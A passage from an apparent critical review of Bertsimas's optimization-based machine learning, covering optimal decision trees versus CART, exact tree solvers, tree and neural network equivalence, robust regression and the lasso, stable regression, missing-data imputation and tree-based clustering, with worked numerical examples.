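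Their results confirm the gain Bertsimas and Dunn reported. With the same depth limit, optimal trees were 1.3 points more accurate than CART's at depth 3 and 1.0 points at depth 4. At depth 4, the average gain was 1.6 points on datasets with more than 250 cases and 0.2 points, within the margin of error, on smaller ones. CART without a depth limit was again slightly but not significantly more accurate than optimal trees of depth 4, and its trees were much larger.

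Bertsimas and Dunn had also suggested that their gain was smaller at depths 3 and 4 because the solver ran out of time. The newer results cast some doubt on this, since the gain from an exact solver was also a little smaller at depth 4 than at depth 3.

Van der Linden and colleagues also refuted three claims that other researchers had made in favor of greedy trees. One was that optimal trees are more likely to overfit. Untuned optimal trees did overfit small samples more than CART's trees of the same depth, but tuning their size removed the problem. In simulations where a small tree had generated the data, tuned optimal trees stayed more accurate than CART's even when many labels were wrong. Bertsimas and Dunn had argued the same in 2017, but mostly from simulations with 100 cases and two features, in which they set OCT's depth to the correct value. Exact search therefore handles noise better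 with trees than it did in regression, where the lasso often beat it.

The difference between the methods did not disappear with more data, which refuted another claim. In one set of simulations, the true tree had depth 3 and eight leaves. With enough data, both methods predicted perfectly, but CART used 11 leaves and the optimal method used eight. CART also added more unnecessary splits when there were more features, as the two-drug example would suggest. On a real electricity dataset with 10,000 training cases, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART's had more than a hundred.

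The results contradicted the third claim, that greedy trees stay equally accurate if the amount of data grows in proportion to the size of the true tree. As both grew, the accuracy of greedy trees fell sharply, while that of optimal trees stayed near 100%. A larger true tree requires more correct splits in a row, and CART, which builds trees greedily, can't undo a wrong one.

### Faster exact methods

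In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019), Hu, Rudin and Seltzer developed OSDT, a branch-and-bound method that doesn't use a general MIO solver. It minimizes the share of errors plus a penalty λ for each leaf, and relies on bounds specific to trees. For example, an optimal tree never splits a group that contains less than a fraction 2λ of the data. If two cases have identical features but different labels, every tree must misclassify one of them, which gives a lower bound on the error before the search begins.

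Hu and colleagues also showed that BinOCT, an earlier "optimal" method that Sicco Verwer and Yingqian Zhang had published in 2019, had missed better trees. BinOCT is a different method from OCT. On a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, BinOCT's eight-leaf tree classified 76.7% of the training cases correctly, while OSDT's classified 82.9%. On an artificial dataset called Monk1, the figures were 91.1% and 100%. BinOCT considers only complete trees, in which every path has the same length, so its optimal tree can be worse than a tree of another shape. Only one of the 429 possible shapes for an eight-leaf tree is complete.

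Hu and colleagues could not test OCT because its code was not public. They called some of the example trees in the 2017 paper "clearly suboptimal", but could not tell what had gone wrong. They also found that existing methods often produced optimal or near-optimal trees.

Aghaei and colleagues kept MIO but improved the formulation. They treat each correctly classified case as one unit of flow, which travels from the top of the tree to a leaf that predicts its class. A misclassified case contributes no flow, and the solver maximizes the total flow. This formulation needs no constants like M, and they prove that its bounds are tighter than those of OCT and BinOCT. They also divide the optimization into a main problem, which determines the splits and predictions, and a quick check, which then follows each case down the tree. If the main problem's solution counts a misclassified case as correct,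 the check adds a cutting plane that rules out the mistake.

In their tests, OCT and BinOCT each solved 122 of 240 problems within an hour, while the new method solved as many within 116 seconds. They had to write their own version of OCT, and their datasets had at most 3,196 cases. The new method was also up to 31 points more accurate than OCT on test data. The largest gap was on a dataset of chess endgames, where OCT scored only 58% at depth 4, which illustrates how poor an MIO solution can be when the solver runs out of time.

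The fastest exact methods now mostly use dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems once and reuses the answers. Once a tree's first question is fixed, the best left branch doesn't depend on the right one. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that general MIO solvers don't use this independence. STreeD, one such dynamic programming method, can find optimal trees of depth 4 for 100,000 cases with about 250 yes-or-no features, or for a million cases with about 150. In the worst case, its running time still grows exponentially with the number of features and the size of the tree.

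These results support Bertsimas's view that exact solutions are worth seeking, but weaken the case for using general MIO solvers to find them. MIO's main remaining advantage is flexibility. For example, by adding a constraint, Aghaei and colleagues can require a tree to detect a minimum share of cancer cases or to have similar error rates for different racial groups.

Newer solvers also handle continuous features without first turning them into yes-or-no questions. Van den Bos (2025) developed CODTree, a branch-and-bound method that finds optimal classification and regression trees on such data for any maximum depth. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* extends exact search to curved splits, but a quadratic split on 10 features is equivalent to a flat split on 65, so the number of possibilities grows very quickly.

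### Can a tree match a neural network?

Bertsimas and coauthors proved in 2018 that for any neural network of several common types, there is an OCT-H tree with the same accuracy on the training data. Bertsimas and Stellato summarize the result in *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) and add that the tree can be very deep, but that in experiments OCT-H trees of depth less than 10 performed comparably to neural networks.

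*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives rules for converting a common type of neural network into a decision tree. Each neuron in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A hyperplane split can test whether the sum is positive. Once the tree has tested every neuron in the first layer, that layer's outputs are linear functions of the original features, so the tree can test the second layer the same way. The last splits compare the network's final outputs to find the predicted class.

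The resulting tree may need one split per neuron on each path. A network with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons, though many can't occur. The reverse conversion, from tree to network, is much more compact. *A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-set Classification* (2026) turns a hyperplane tree into a network with one layer for the splits, one that combines them into paths and one that combines the paths into classes.

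The 2018 theorem is also weaker than it sounds. A tree with no size limit can keep splitting until every distinct training case has its own leaf, so even an ordinary tree that splits on one feature at a time can match any network's training accuracy. The theorem doesn't show that the tree predicts new cases as well as the network does, that it is small or that an algorithm can find it. The experiments are more relevant, but a tree of depth 9 can have 511 splits. If each split combines 20 features, the tree has more than 10,000 weights, and nobody could read it as a set of simple rules.

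Limiting the number of features in each split makes OCT-H easier to read but removes some of the flexibility that lets it compete with neural networks. The interpretability argument is strongest for small trees with single-feature splits, but these fall well short of random forests in the 2017 benchmark. Even a small tree may be only one of many that fit about equally well, as Yao objected. Researchers have begun to address this by exploring the whole set of near-optimal trees.

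### From prediction to treatment

*Optimal Prescriptive Trees* (Bertsimas, Dunn and Mundru, 2019) uses records of patients' features, treatments and outcomes to build trees that recommend treatments. Each leaf estimates how its patients would do under each treatment and recommends the best one. The objective is a weighted sum of the estimated outcomes under the recommended treatments and the error in predicting the outcomes that patients actually had. Optimizing only the first term would favor groups in which a drug happened to do well by luck. If only the prediction error counted, the tree might use up its splits on features such as age that predict how ill patients will be but don't affect which treatment suits them. If doctors gave a drug mainly to healthier patients for reasons missing from the records, the tree will overrate the drug, even if the two terms are well balanced and the tree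 is certified as optimal.

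## Robustness, missing data and clustering

Bertsimas also relies on robust optimization, which chooses the solution that has the best worst-case result across a specified set of possible errors. A delivery company, for example, might assume that any trip can take up to 20% longer than planned and pick the schedule with the smallest worst-case delay. In regression, the errors are usually in the measurements.

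### The lasso as protection against errors

Let X and y be the measurements and outcomes, as before, and let w be the list of coefficients. Suppose the recorded measurements are slightly wrong and the correct table is X + Δ. Column j of Δ, written Δⱼ, holds the errors in variable j. The analyst assumes only that each column has length at most λ, so ‖Δⱼ‖₂ ≤ λ. With 100 cases and λ = 1, this allows typical errors of 0.1 in each variable. The worst case is then

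max ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ = ‖y − Xw‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁

Minimizing the worst-case error is therefore the same as minimizing the ordinary error plus the lasso's penalty, as earlier researchers had proved. In *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014), Bertsimas and Copenhaver worked out when such results hold for other kinds of error and other penalties.

Let r = y − Xw be the residuals, the part of the outcomes that the model leaves unexplained. The errors change the residuals to r − Σ wⱼΔⱼ. By the triangle inequality, a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the new residuals have length at most ‖r‖₂ + Σ|wⱼ|‖Δⱼ‖₂. Since no column Δⱼ is longer than λ, this is at most ‖r‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁.

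The second step is to find errors that reach this bound. Let Δⱼ = −λ sign(wⱼ) r/‖r‖₂, so that every column has length λ. Each term −wⱼΔⱼ then points in the same direction as r and has length λ|wⱼ|, so the lengths add up exactly. If r is zero, any unit vector can replace r/‖r‖₂.

In an example with two cases and two variables, X is the identity matrix, y = (5, 3), w = (2, −1) and λ = 0.5. The residuals are (3, 4), which have length 5, and the absolute values of the coefficients sum to 3. The formula gives a worst case of 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. Errors of (−0.3, −0.4) in the first column of X and (0.3, 0.4) in the second produce this worst case by changing the residuals to (3.9, 5.2), which have length 6.5.

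Large coefficients are risky because they multiply errors in the data. With λ = 0.5, a model with coefficients of 10 and −9 has residuals of length 4 on the recorded data but 13.5 in the worst case. A model with coefficients of 1 and 0 fits the recorded data less well, with residuals of length 5, but its worst case is 5.5.

The formula uses the length of the residuals, while the lasso uses half the squared length. The two problems produce the same models as λ varies, but at different values of λ. If the best robust model has residuals of length 5, the lasso gives the same model with a penalty of 5λ. The lasso penalty an analyst chooses therefore does not equal the size of the errors the model can withstand. Bertsimas and Copenhaver treat this as a technicality.

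Other assumptions about the errors lead to other penalties. If the analyst limits the size of the whole table of errors instead of each column, the penalty becomes λ‖w‖₂, the ridge penalty without the square. Some assumptions don't correspond to any penalty of this kind. If each entry can be wrong by up to λ, the worst case lies between the results with penalties λ‖w‖₁ and √n λ‖w‖₁, where n is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, those penalties differ by a factor of 100. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that in such cases the robust and penalized problems may share no solution, however the analyst sets the penalty.

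Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys put the lasso's robustness ahead of its sparsity because the equation for the lasso holds for every dataset, while theorems that the lasso finds the right variables depend on strict assumptions that are hard to check. They add that analysts who exempt a variable from the penalty because they know it belongs in the model leave its coefficient unprotected. This is a good point about measured variables, but their example is the intercept, the constant term in a regression. Its column contains only ones, so it has no measurement error.

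The equation also doesn't explain why the lasso predicted well in the simulations described earlier, where the outcomes were noisy but the measurements were exact.

Yuling Yao, reviewing the book, interprets the equivalence in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before seeing the data. The lasso's coefficients are the most probable ones given the data and a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Yao argues that people use the lasso because they want a model that withstands small errors in the data, not because they believe real coefficients follow a Laplace distribution. On this view, a prior can be useful even if it describes no real population, and how strong it should be depends on the errors the model should withstand.

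The book's result applies to single best estimates in linear regression. Yao asked whether, for other models, one could construct priors that keep predictions good when new data come from a slightly different distribution. A reader replied that one can instead make the model of the data more robust and keep the prior as a description of reality. Yao thought both approaches were Bayesian.

### Stable regression

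Bertsimas and Paskov (2020), in *Stable Regression*, used robust optimization to test the book's principle that optimization beats randomization. In the usual random split, the training set determines the coefficients and the validation set determines the penalty, so a different split can produce a different model. Bertsimas and Paskov instead fit the model to the hardest training set of a given size k:

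min over w, max over z: Σ zᵢ|yᵢ − xᵢᵀw| + λΣ|wⱼ|, where Σ zᵢ = k

Here zᵢ is 1 if case i is in the training set and 0 if it is in the validation set. For given coefficients, the hardest training set contains the k cases with the largest errors. If four cases have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and k = 2, the cases with errors of 3 and 10 are chosen, and they contribute 13 to the objective.

This problem can be solved without MIO because allowing fractional values of zᵢ doesn't change the worst case. Linear programming duality then turns it into minimizing kθ + Σuᵢ + λΣ|wⱼ|, subject to θ + uᵢ ≥ |yᵢ − xᵢᵀw| and uᵢ ≥ 0. In the example, θ = 3 and a u of 7 for the last case again give 2 × 3 + 7 = 13. For a fixed penalty, a solver can find the global optimum quickly. It took about a minute and a half with 30,000 cases and 1,000 variables.

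Bertsimas and Paskov tested the method on ten real datasets and two artificial ones. They repeated each test 1,000 times, setting aside a random 10% of the cases as a test set each time. They also compared it with cross-validation, which divides the data into five or ten parts and uses each part in turn for validation. With the lasso penalty, stable regression reduced the average squared error on the test sets by these amounts:

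| Compared with | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Random split, 50% for training | 10.82% |
| Random split, 60% for training | 5.31% |
| Random split, 70% for training | 3.51% |
| Random split, 80% for training | 2.15% |
| Random split, 90% for training | 0.31% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.75% |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.43% |

The large gain in the first row comes at least partly from using more data. The random method fits its coefficients to half the available cases, while the robust method examines all of them to find the hardest half. Bertsimas and Paskov acknowledge that cross-validation is a fairer comparison because it also uses all the cases, and the gain over it is close to zero. Even this comparison seems to have put cross-validation at a disadvantage because, by their description, they kept the coefficients from the training set that gave the lowest validation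 error. Analysts normally use cross-validation only to choose the penalty, then refit the model to all the data.

The method's effect on stability was also uneven. Compared with cross-validation, it reduced variation by an average of less than 1% in the coefficients and 22–26% in the chosen penalty, though a few datasets account for much of the reduction in the penalty's variation. The penalty varied less than with five-fold cross-validation on six datasets and more on five.

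More distinctively, the method identifies which cases are hard to predict. On a dataset of more than 100,000 observations of diabetes patients, Bertsimas and Paskov used an optimal classification tree to describe the hardest training set. The hard cases included patients whose blood sugar had varied widely and those whose blood sugar was still high after more than 221 days on medication.

But the method can be sensitive to bad data. A mistyped outcome usually produces a large error, so it is likely to end up in the hardest training set. In statistics, a "robust" method usually gives such outliers less influence, whereas this one can give them more.

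Random splitting also gives a reasonable estimate of the error on new cases from the same population, because a random validation set resembles the rest of the data. Stable regression leaves the cases with the smallest errors for validation, which makes the model look too accurate. Bertsimas and Paskov themselves used random test sets to measure their method's accuracy. Their results support robust training as a modest alternative to cross-validation but don't show that optimization can replace randomization. *Stable Classification* (2022) extends the approach to models that predict categories.

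### Filling in missing data

Most machine-learning methods need complete tables, but real tables often have gaps. Imputation fills the gaps with estimates, for example by replacing each missing value with the variable's average. Bertsimas, Pawlowski and Zhuo (2018), in *From Predictive Methods to Missing Data Imputation*, treat the missing entries as unknowns in one optimization problem, along with the model that predicts them. They call their algorithm opt.impute.

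One version fills gaps using similar cases. For numerical data, it minimizes Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ‖x̂ᵢ − x̂ⱼ‖², where x̂ᵢ is case i with its gaps filled in, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if case j is one of the K nearest neighbors of case i. The first sum covers only cases with gaps, and the known entries can't change. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Fill the gaps with a first guess, such as the averages.
2. Hold the values fixed, and find the K nearest neighbors of each incomplete case.
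3. Hold the neighbors fixed, and update the missing values. One way is to replace each with the average for the case's neighbors and for any incomplete cases that have it as a neighbor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective almost stops improving.

Suppose one patient is 40 with a blood pressure of 120, another is 60 with a blood pressure of 150, and a third is 52 with no recorded blood pressure. With K = 1 and unscaled variables, if the first guess is the average, 135, the 60-year-old is the nearest neighbor. The algorithm fills in 150, and the objective is 8² = 64. If the first guess is 120, the 40-year-old is the nearest neighbor. The algorithm then keeps 120 and stops at an objective of 12² = 144, because changing only the neighbor or only the blood pressure can't lower it.

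The algorithm reaches only a local optimum and provides no certificate of optimality. Bertsimas, Pawlowski and Zhuo start it from several guesses and keep the best result, but state that it may still miss the global minimum. They also tried MIO solvers but found that these took too long to certify a solution.

Two other versions predict the missing values, one with support vector machines (a standard method for classification and regression) and the other with decision trees. To choose a version for each dataset, the researchers hide some of the known entries and see which version recovers them best.

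They tested this combined method on 84 public datasets with up to 5,875 cases, hiding between 10% and 50% of the entries. The competitors were averages, two nearest-neighbor methods, Bayesian principal component analysis, and predictive mean matching, which copies observed values from cases with similar predictions. The combined method's average error was 8.3% lower than that of the best competitor, chosen for each dataset in the same way. With half the entries missing, the better imputation also raised the accuracy of classification models that used the completed data from 84.4% to 86.1%, and the share of variance that regression models explained from 0.315 to 0.339.

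It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the optimization. The fairest test compares their nearest-neighbor version with the standard nearest-neighbor method. The optimized version's average error was only about 0.005 lower, when typical errors were between 0.10 and 0.17. That difference was not statistically significant, although the optimized version ranked better across the datasets.

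Of the three versions, the tree-based one had the lowest error on the most datasets. For numerical variables, however, its tree was a single leaf containing a penalized regression, with no splits. The software for this included glmnet.

A lower objective did not always mean better imputation. On a small dataset of iris flowers, the imputation error sometimes rose slightly late in a run while the objective was still falling. Bertsimas, Pawlowski and Zhuo suggest that the algorithm was overfitting the known entries. A solution certified as optimal could overfit them too.

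These comparisons come from the method's developers, who did not test an important competitor, missForest. It fills in missing values using random forests, an approach whose results the developers themselves described as promising. *Missing Value Imputation via Mathematical Optimization with Instance-and-Feature Neighborhoods*, by other researchers, builds on opt.impute and describes it as high-performing.

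Analysts who need confidence intervals usually prefer multiple imputation, which fills in each missing value several times to show how uncertain it is. A multiple-imputation version of opt.impute beat mice, the standard package, by smaller margins. With half the entries missing, it raised classification accuracy by 0.5 percentage points.

Bertsimas's later work suggests that accurate imputation matters less when the goal is prediction. In *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2024), Bertsimas and colleagues prove that filling gaps with the average is optimal in the limit of large datasets, even though it was among the least accurate methods in the 2018 tests. This is likely because few real values exactly equal the average, so a flexible model can learn to treat the filled-in entries differently. Filling gaps with the most common category is not optimal even in the limit,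 because those entries look the same as real ones. Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2024), in *Adaptive Optimization for Prediction with Missing Data*, go further and optimize the prediction directly. In their linear models, the coefficients depend on which variables are available. A model that predicts loan defaults might, for instance, give more weight to employment history when an applicant's income is missing. Bertsimas and his coauthors show that some of these models are equivalent to learning the imputation rule and the regression together. This approach fits the book's argument better than opt.impute does, because it optimizes the prediction the analyst ultimately wants.

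### Clustering with trees

Clustering divides cases into groups when there are no known outcomes to learn from. A shop might use it to find types of customers. Standard methods such as k-means assign each customer to a group but give no simple rule for who belongs in it. In *Interpretable clustering*, Bertsimas, Orfanoudaki and Wiberg (2020) use a decision tree whose leaves are the clusters. The path to a leaf describes the customers in that cluster, for example those under 30 who shop at least weekly.

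The tree needs a different objective from a classification tree because the data have no labels. The method can optimize several standard measures of how compact and well separated the clusters are. One is the silhouette, which for each case is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the case's average distance to the others in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means the case is much closer to its own cluster than to the next nearest.

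The silhouette also helps determine the number of clusters. Suppose four customers spend $0, $1, $10 and $11 a week. Splitting them at $5 gives two clusters with an average silhouette of 0.90. Also separating the first two customers lowers the average to 0.45, because a customer alone in a cluster scores zero by convention. K-means, by contrast, minimizes the total squared distance within clusters, and the lowest achievable total never rises when the user allows more clusters, so the user has to choose the number in some other way.

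Bertsimas, Orfanoudaki and Wiberg formulate the problem with MIO but solve it approximately by coordinate descent, which improves one part of the tree at a time. Like the book's classification trees, the resulting tree is only locally optimal and has no certificate of optimality. The silhouette makes exact search especially hard because it depends on the distances between all pairs of cases, about 50 million pairs for 10,000 cases.

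They report that the trees performed as well as or better than other clustering methods on artificial and real datasets, and were much easier to interpret. This is a good result for trees, since simple splits restrict the shapes that clusters can take. A diagonal boundary, for example, may need many splits, which makes the rules hard to read. But a high silhouette score shows only that the groups are compact and far apart, and real groups with long or curved shapes can score low. A shop would still have to check whether its customer types are useful, for example whether they respond differently to a discount.
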